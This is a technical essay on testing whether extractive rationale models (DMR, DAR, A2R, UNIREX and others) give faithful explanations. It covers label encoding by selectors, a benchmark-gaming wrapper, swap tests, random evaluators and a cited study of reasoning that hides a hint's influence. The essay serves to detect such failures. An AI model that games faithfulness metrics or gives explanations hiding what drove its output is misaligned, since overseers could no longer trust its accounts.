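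The theoretical claim is too strong, however, because a selector can still encode the label in its choice of which values to keep. Suppose the input is two independent, fair coin flips and the label equals the second. The selector keeps only the first coin if it equals the label and otherwise keeps nothing, and random flips replace the dropped coins. The first coin in the filled-in input then equals the label 75% of the time, even though the original first coin is independent of the label. The filled-in inputs are still pairs of independent, fair coins, so matching the distribution of inputs doesn't rule out this encoding. Training with a moderate penalty would avoid it in this example, because keeping the second coin predicts the label perfectly.

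Ellinson and colleagues test the method on tables of numbers, digit images and gene data, and it would also need changes for reviews. A rationale of 15 words in a review of 145 would leave 130 random replacements, many of them praise or complaints from other reviews, and these could easily outweigh the rationale. The exclusion guarantee would be weaker too, because a word with a mask value of 0.1 still contributes a tenth of its embedding.

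### Correlations that the selector creates

A predictor can learn to classify from meaningless words even if no selector has first inferred the class. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a predictor trained on randomly selected words reached about 95% training accuracy, while a full-text classifier got only about 58% on the same words. Soft targets would not prevent this, because a predictor can associate an accidental pattern with a probability of 80% as easily as with a class label.

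Their remedy is an attacker, a second selector that tries to make the predictor wrong. Suppose the original selector keeps a full stop in positive reviews, and the predictor has learned to answer "positive" when it receives one. Negative reviews contain full stops too, so the attacker can keep one there and get the same answer. If the predictor relies on real praise, the attacker will have more trouble finding some in a negative review. With $z$ for the ordinary rationale and $z_A$ for the attacker's, the objectives for two classes are

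$$\min_{\text{attacker}} \text{CE}\big(1-y,\; p(z_A)\big) \qquad \min_{\text{predictor}} \text{CE}\big(y,\; p(z)\big) + \text{CE}\big((0.5,\,0.5),\; p(z_A)\big)$$

The attacker searches for words that lead to the wrong class, and the predictor learns to favor no class when given those words. The ordinary selector still learns from the label loss and its penalties. Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks.

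A negative review can also contain real praise, and the attacker may find it. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor still treats it as positive. Let $P_1$ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector finds the praise and $P_2$ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker does. For equally many reviews of each class, the predictor's best output is

$$1 - \frac{P_2}{2(P_1 + P_2)}$$

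which is at least 75% positive as long as $P_2$ is no larger than $P_1$.

The same calculation applies to a full stop. If both networks can find one in every review, $P_1 = P_2 = 1$ and the predictor's best output is 75%, above the 50% that the remedy aims for. For praise that occurs in every positive review and a fifth of the negative ones, the best output is 92%. The label loss on positive reviews is then 0.29 for the full stop and 0.09 for praise, whereas without the attacker both could reach zero. The remedy therefore favours praise over the full stop, but still partly rewards the code. It also pulls the predictor's probabilities towards 50%, which would make it harder to match a confident teacher.

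In ordinary models the attacker succeeded very often, and with the remedy its success rate fell to about 50%. Liu and colleagues take the high rate as evidence that the predictors had learned trivial patterns. But a review that criticises the aroma may praise the taste, especially in the decorrelated data, which over-represent reviews whose ratings disagree. The attacker may have selected some of this praise instead of punctuation.

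Agreement with annotators gives separate support. Adding the attacker to the basic design raised F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points in all nine beer settings, and adding it to FR raised F1 by 0.2 to 6.9 points across twelve beer and hotel settings with recurrent networks. All these results come from a single random seed.

### Fragments that the teacher has never seen

The 58% in the random-word experiment may be too low, because the classifier had learned from full reviews and then received texts with nine tenths of the words missing. Any method that runs a frozen full-text teacher on rationales has this problem. DAR does this during training, and Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure of classifying the full text first does it too. Zheng and colleagues criticise that procedure for this reason.

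A bad rationale can look good when the masked input is unfamiliar to the teacher. Suppose the teacher outputs 78% negative when every word is masked. If it gives the full review 80%, an empty rationale has a divergence of only 0.001. A sensible rationale might produce 60%, because the teacher handles short fragments badly, and its divergence would be 0.09. A selector trained to minimize this divergence would favor the empty rationale.

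Hase and colleagues therefore argue for comparing a model's predictions only on inputs like those it was trained on. They base this on Jacovi and Goldberg's point about what people expect from an explanation. Readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data, not how its initial weights happen to respond to a row of zeros.

DMR avoids the problem by never running its teacher on a rationale. But because it trains its own teacher, it could also train that teacher on randomly masked copies of the reviews, as Hase and colleagues recommend, and then use it to check the rationales.

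The masks in the teacher's training need to be random. Training a new classifier on the selector's own rationales would also prepare it for short texts, but would reintroduce encoding. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that such a classifier can reward methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features. It would learn to associate a lone comma with a label, just as the original predictor did.

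### A teacher that relies on the wrong remarks

In the raw beer reviews, the ratings of different aspects are correlated, so a teacher that predicts the smell rating may rely on remarks about taste. If it does, a faithful explanation has to include those remarks, and it gets a low F1 because annotators marked the sentences about smell.

The earlier example with smell and taste shows what DMR would do. Remarks about smell predict the rating correctly 90% of the time and remarks about taste 75.6%. Suppose the teacher uses only taste and outputs 75.6% or 24.4% positive accordingly. Good remarks about smell come with good remarks about taste in 82% of reviews, so the teacher's average output for them is

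$$0.82 \times 0.756 + 0.18 \times 0.244 = 0.664$$

A predictor that receives only the remarks about smell can do no better than this average when it tries to match the teacher. The lowest achievable losses for the two rationales are:

| Rationale | Label loss | Divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Remarks about smell | 0.325 | 0.083 |
| Remarks about taste | 0.556 | 0 |

The divergence is lower for taste than for smell, but DMR's selector learns only from the label loss, which is lower for smell. Even if the predictor is trained with equal weight on both losses, the label loss is 0.374 for smell and 0.556 for taste, so training still pushes the selector towards smell. The rationale would look sensible and have a high F1, but the predictor's probabilities would be partly copied from a teacher that didn't use smell at all. Anyone who took the rationale as an explanation of the teacher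 would wrongly conclude that the teacher had relied on smell.

The divergence could expose the flaw only if it trained the selector without a label loss pulling the selector towards better evidence. Removing the flaw from the teacher requires changing its training data. Most rationale papers use the decorrelated beer reviews for this reason, so their F1 scores can't show whether a method would reveal such flaws in a teacher.

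Planted cues raise the same question. In the earlier test with a misleading punctuation mark at the start of each review, the basic design almost always selected the first sentence. Its F1 fell sharply, so it failed as a way of finding remarks about aroma. But if the predictor did classify by the punctuation mark, it was correct for the rationale to include it.

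## Testing whether matching made the explanation faithful

A low matching loss and a high F1 against annotators' rationales don't establish that an explanation is faithful. A rationale can reproduce the full-text prediction by acting as a code for it, and it can agree with annotators while the model relies on other words. Anyone with the data and source code for a rationale model can test faithfulness more directly by training the model with and without matching and comparing the results.

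### Naming the model and the claim

The first step is to write down which network the rationale is supposed to explain. With DMR, it could be the predictor or the full-text teacher, and testing the teacher requires running the teacher itself on the selected words.

The test should also specify what the rationale is meant to show about the network, because this can reverse the verdict. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that common criteria can rank the same two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because highlighted words alone don't specify what is being claimed. Highlighting "pretty gross" could mean that these words are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. Matching the full-text prediction addresses only the first claim.

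The main example is US credit law, which requires a lender that refuses a loan to give its principal reasons. Under the official guidance for credit scoring systems, the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Suppose a low income and a short credit history would each have led to refusal. A notice that mentions only the income is enough to reproduce the decision, but it seems to break the rule. A model trained by matching could produce such a notice with a loss of zero.

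### Training the versions to compare

For DMR, the comparison needs four versions, one without matching, two with a single matching loss each, and one with both losses. Huang and colleagues left out the version with feature matching alone. In all four, the selector should receive only the text, since a selector that also receives the true label can pass it on through the words it selects. Accuracy on separate development reviews, rather than test scores, should determine when to stop training each version.

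All versions should also keep the same amount of text. When Dai and Goebel raised the share of image patches in the rationale, accuracy generally rose, so a version that keeps more can score better without explaining better. Setting the same target length doesn't guarantee equal lengths. In their experiments, one small BERT model kept 10.3% of the tokens even though they had lowered its target to 9.5%.

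Each version needs several training runs because accuracy varies with the random seed. Without a teacher, the accuracy of Dai and Goebel's smallest image model had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across seeds. If both versions in a comparison vary this much, the difference between single runs has a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Averaging ten runs of each version reduces this to 2.4 points.

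### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two most common tests of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to class $j$, the class it predicts from the full text $x$. Sufficiency, which came up earlier, is $m(x)_j - m(r)_j$ for a rationale $r$, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness compares the full text with $x \setminus r$, the text without the rationale:

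$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

It should be high, because removing the rationale should weaken the prediction.

Suppose the model assigns the negative class a probability of 0.90 from a full review, 0.88 from the rationale alone and 0.86 from the remaining words. Sufficiency is 0.02 and the KL divergence from the full text to the rationale is 0.002, so the two predictions match closely. But comprehensiveness is only 0.04, and the divergence from the full text to the remaining words is 0.007. If a close match were enough to make an explanation faithful, the words the selector dropped would explain the prediction almost as well as the words it kept.

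This result has at least two possible explanations, and running the model on an empty text helps to tell them apart. If the empty text also gives about 0.85, the model leans towards negative whatever it receives, and the rationale adds only three points. If it gives 0.50, both parts of the review contain strong evidence, perhaps because the reviewer made the same complaint twice. In that case, the rationale is enough for the prediction but contains only some of the evidence for it.

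The two scores should appear separately. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which some researchers do to get a single number, gives

$$\big(m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j\big) - \big(m(x)_j - m(r)_j\big) = m(r)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

The full-text probability cancels out, so the combined score in the example would still be 0.02 if that probability were 0.60.

Confidence also affects the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* notes that comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's probability on the full text. Output matching tends to make a predictor's probabilities less extreme. If it lowers the average full-text probability from 0.98 to 0.85, the highest possible comprehensiveness falls by 13 points even if the rationales are identical. Dividing comprehensiveness by the full-text probability removes this effect.

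Both measures also require the model to process incomplete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires agreement and validity. Agreement means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone changes the input, and validity means that the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. The paper comes from Guide Labs and presents the company's own language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and so meets the validity condition for masking. Still, the condition is reasonable, and Hase and colleagues argued for much the same thing in 2021.

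DMR's predictor doesn't meet this requirement because it never receives a review with the rationale removed. A large drop on the remaining words could mean only that such input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues' remedy can fix this by adding the same randomly masked reviews, with their ordinary labels, to the training data for all four versions.

### When the training loss is also the test

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* shows this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness by wrapping a program around an existing classifier. A second network detects whether the input is an original text, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. Original texts go to the classifier. For an explanation on its own, the program outputs 100% for the class that the explanation supports,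 and for a text without its explanation, it outputs 0% for that class.

On movie reviews, the program raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4. The explanations were still the 10% of tokens with the most attention, so they had not become any more faithful. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the program raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen tokens from 0.10 to 0.75, well above the 0.31 that the best real method scored without it.

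Training can have a similar effect to building such a program into a rationale model, which nobody would do on purpose. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) trains a text classifier directly on losses for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The classifier predicts from the full text, unlike the predictor in DMR, and a learned extractor or a fixed rule scores the words. The table shows results on single sentences from movie reviews, averaged over three training runs and five rationale lengths.

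| Source of the word scores | Faithfulness losses | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor sharing the classifier's encoder | Both | 0.302 | 0.113 |
| Extractor sharing the classifier's encoder | Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 |
| Extractor sharing the classifier's encoder | Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| Separate extractor | None | 0.142 | 0.255 |
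| Integrated gradients, a post-hoc method | None | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Words that annotators marked | Both | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Words that annotators did not mark | Both | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Random scores | Both | 0.171 | 0.327 |

The row with the sufficiency loss alone is the most relevant to distribution matching, because that loss also trains the rationale to preserve the full-text prediction. Sufficiency is much better than without any faithfulness loss, but comprehensiveness is only slightly better (0.166 against 0.142). The two rows use different extractors, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that training for a match doesn't by itself make the prediction depend on the selected words. Training with both comprehensiveness and sufficiency losses, using KL divergence for the latter, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.306 and a sufficiency of 0.131.

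The random scores are more troubling, because a classifier trained with them has higher comprehensiveness than an ordinary classifier explained by integrated gradients. The classifier can't rely on the particular words that will be removed from a test sentence, because nothing in the sentence indicates which ones they are. It has probably learned to become less certain when words are missing, which is a mild form of what the wrapper program does. Its sufficiency is worse than the ordinary classifier's, so the gain is limited to one measure. The classifier also trained on the kind of incomplete texts that the test uses, so it meets Madsen and colleagues' condition for validity. Training on masked texts is useful for testing only if the loss doesn't also reward the result that the test measures.

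The same caution applies to DMR's output loss. A low divergence on new reviews shows that the predictor can reproduce the teacher's outputs beyond the training data. But a selector that uses commas and full stops as a code can use them on new reviews too. Before relying on a test, one should therefore check whether the method trained for it:

| Measurement | Methods that train for it directly |
|---|---|
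| Predictor on the rationale against teacher on the full text | DMR |
| Predictor on the rationale against predictor on the full text | MCD |
| Prediction without the rationale against full-text prediction | MRD, UNIREX |
| Accuracy of the predictor on full texts | MCD, PLMR |
| Accuracy of a full-text teacher on the rationale | DAR |
| Accuracy on the rationale of a network trained on random subsets | REAL-X |

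### Giving the predictor the full text

The swap test gives the trained predictor the full text instead of the rationale. If the predictor has learned what the words mean, it should usually still predict the right class, since the full text contains the whole rationale.

The basic design's predictor failed this test in the DAR paper by Liu and colleagues, where it recognised only 1% of the positive full texts for hotel service, with 100% precision. The annotated test set has 101 positive and 99 negative reviews, so these figures fit a predictor that correctly called one review positive and called all the others negative. Its accuracy would then be 50%, about the same as guessing, even though it gave the same answer for all but one review. Recall for each class is therefore more informative than accuracy.

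Liu and colleagues conclude that the predictor had learned peculiarities of the rationales. Input length could also explain its poor performance on full reviews, because a network trained on 15-word fragments may handle a 150-word review badly even if it has learned what the words mean. Testing the predictor on the passages that annotators marked would help to decide between these explanations, because for hotel service those passages make up 11.5% of the text, almost the same share as the rationales. If the predictor also fails on these short, clearly relevant passages, it has probably learned a code or some other peculiarity.

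Liu and colleagues ran the swap test on the basic design and on DAR, and DAR's predictor passed for most aspects. They compared DMR with the other methods only by overlap. DMR's feature loss should help it pass the swap test, because it makes the predictor's features for rationales and full texts similar on average. Someone could check this in an afternoon with the published code. They should also compare the predictions from the rationale and the full text for each review.

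Passing the test doesn't rule out a code, since a flexible predictor can learn one and still classify whole reviews correctly.

### An evaluator trained on random subsets

Testing whether the words themselves support the prediction requires a network that has never adapted to the selector. Jethani and colleagues train such a network, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the input features. Its accuracy on the rationales indicates how informative the selected words are, apart from any code the selector uses to signal the prediction through its choice of words.

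On chest X-rays, the evaluator exposed problems that accuracy with each method's own predictor had not shown. L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor, close to the 78.0% of a classifier that received the whole image, but only 54.0% with the evaluator. About half of the images showed an enlarged heart, so 54.0% is only slightly better than guessing. Two other methods that train the selector and predictor together fell to about 52%.

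The evaluator needs two changes before it can be used to audit DMR. Its random subsets are almost never as short as a rationale, so the share of kept words should vary from review to review and sometimes be 5% or less. To test whether the rationale supports the teacher's prediction, the evaluator should also be trained to predict the teacher's full-text probabilities instead of the labels. The evaluator's divergence from the teacher can then be compared across the four versions. If matching lowers DMR's own divergence but not the evaluator's, the predictor has become better at imitating the teacher, but the selected words are no more informative than before.

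A good score with the evaluator is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the evaluator can expose meaningless tokens but can't catch every word chosen just to signal the model's prediction. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes how to cheat with a single word per review. Someone who has the evaluator can try words one by one and show one that makes it predict the same class as the model. Someone who doesn't have it can train copies on the same data. When four copies voted on which word to show, the real evaluator still classified 84% of movie reviews correctly.

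### Random words and planted cues

Every score so far should be compared with the score for words chosen at random from the same review, with the same total length and number of separate phrases as the rationale. If the random words preserve the prediction almost as well, a good sufficiency score is little evidence that the rationale is faithful. This can happen when most of a review expresses the same opinion. Random rationales should also be tested in training. If a predictor trained with matching on them improves as much as one trained on the selector's rationales, the improvement comes from how the predictor handles incomplete texts.

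The most direct test uses data whose correct explanation is known. In one artificial dataset from Jethani and colleagues, each example has eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the label, so a correct explanation always includes the eleventh. The next table gives the results. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

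| Method | Relevant features selected | Irrelevant share of the selection | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 98.4% | 10.7% | 0.782 | 0.774 |
| L2X | 78.5% | 22.0% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 80.6% | 1.3% | 0.803 | 0.740 |

INVASE, which trains its selector and predictor together, ranks best under its own predictor and worst under the evaluator. In most examples it left out the eleventh number, which its own predictor could infer from which other numbers were selected. The evaluator's ranking fits the known answer better, though it does not show that REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE.

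A similar test for reviews could add a made-up word to 80% of the negative training reviews and 20% of the positive ones. After training, the tester would first check that the model uses the word, by adding it to test reviews or removing it and recording how the prediction changes, because a faithful rationale can omit a word the model ignores. If the prediction changes, a faithful rationale should usually contain the word. The earlier tests with planted cues and bad starting points mostly measured overlap with human annotations instead, which lowers a rationale's score for including a cue that the model uses.

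A test of claims about the teacher should use a made-up word that is associated with the negative label only in the teacher's training data. In the data for the selector and predictor, the word should be equally common in both classes. DMR would probably fail this test, because its selector learns only from the labels.

### Divergences when predictions are almost certain

KL divergence, though convenient for comparing the four versions, depends strongly on how confident their predictions are. If a predictor gives a class 50% probability from the full text and 51% from the rationale, the divergence is 0.0002. If it gives 99% from the full text, the divergence is 0.003 when the rationale gives 98% and 0.036 when the rationale gives 99.99%. All three differences are about one percentage point, yet the largest divergence is about 180 times the smallest. Since output matching changes a predictor's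 confidence, a difference in divergence between versions may have little to do with their rationales.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, found related problems in language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by computing the KL divergence between its answers with and without access to that reasoning. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to language-model judges, one model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other's in 54.3%. The KL measure ranked the models in the wrong order. When answers were nearly certain, a second KL measure, for how much the answer depends directly on the question, rose and fell irregularly with the model's certainty.

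Measures based on gradients, which estimate how strongly each token affects the answer, put the two models in the expected order and varied more smoothly as certainty changed. But with only two models, a measure has an even chance of getting the order right by chance, so the experiment shows that a KL measure can mislead without establishing that gradients are reliable. A simpler precaution for class probabilities is to report the average absolute difference in probability and the share of reviews whose predicted class changes, along with the divergence and the entropy of the predictions.

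Jia and colleagues measure the sufficiency of reasoning with a separate reference model to avoid circularity, much as EVAL-X does. They point out that sufficient reasoning contains enough information for the answer, but the model may not have used it. The same is true of rationales.

### What researchers have measured for matching

The studies closest to this audit don't isolate the effect of distribution matching on these tests. Huang and colleagues removed DMR's losses one after the other but scored the results by overlap with human annotations. The A2R paper switched off its matching term in the test with a bad starting point, which made almost no difference for palate. But that test measured which sentence the selector chose, not whether the prediction depended on it.

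Chan and colleagues come closest to testing how matching affects sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They compared A2R with other methods, and it scored well on the two measures combined but poorly on classification. They did not test A2R without its matching term, so the good score could come from its basic design rather than from matching. A2R's rationale predictor also never trains on full texts or on texts without their rationales, so its scores may partly reflect how it responds to unfamiliar input.

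Based on the losses and Chan and colleagues' results, I expect matching to improve sufficiency and have little effect on comprehensiveness. It is harder to guess whether matching improves the evaluator's score, because DMR trains only the predictor to match and the effect on the selector is indirect.

### Whether to keep human overlap

Dai and Goebel object to judging rationales by their overlap with human annotations. They describe a model that predicts cancer from radiology reports and selects the hospital's name as its rationale, because biased training data linked that hospital to the diagnosis. An annotator would mark the symptoms, so the rationale would get a low score. But a reader could learn from it what the model had learned and that the diagnosis may be unreliable. They conclude that agreement with people can be "useful to some degree" but isn't an objective measure, and they use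 accuracy at a fixed rationale length instead.

The hospital example is a good argument against treating low overlap as failure, but it depends on the model having used the hospital's name, which the audit must test. Accuracy at a fixed length can't confirm this, because a selector that encodes the diagnosis in punctuation would also be accurate.

High overlap with human annotations can also be misleading, as a small study by Chan and colleagues shows. Five people saw 50 sentences from movie reviews with a model's rationale highlighted, and guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative. For a version of A2R trained on human-marked words, they guessed correctly only 41.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. The highlighted words agreed well with the annotations, but the model's predictions were often wrong, so the words supported the class it hadn't predicted.

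Overlap is still useful to report as a secondary measure. It takes little work to compute once the annotations exist, and it can point to a problem that accuracy misses, as it did for the basic design in the test with a bad starting point. Small differences between high scores mean little, because annotators also disagree with each other. On the movie reviews in ERASER, individual annotators had an average F1 of about 80% against the words the majority selected.

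Overlap is most useful when considered with the other tests. A rationale with low overlap, high comprehensiveness and a good evaluator score probably contains something that the model uses but people wouldn't, like the hospital's name. If removing the name changes the diagnosis, the low overlap is a reason to correct the training data. A rationale with high overlap that fails the other tests is more dangerous, because readers will find it convincing.
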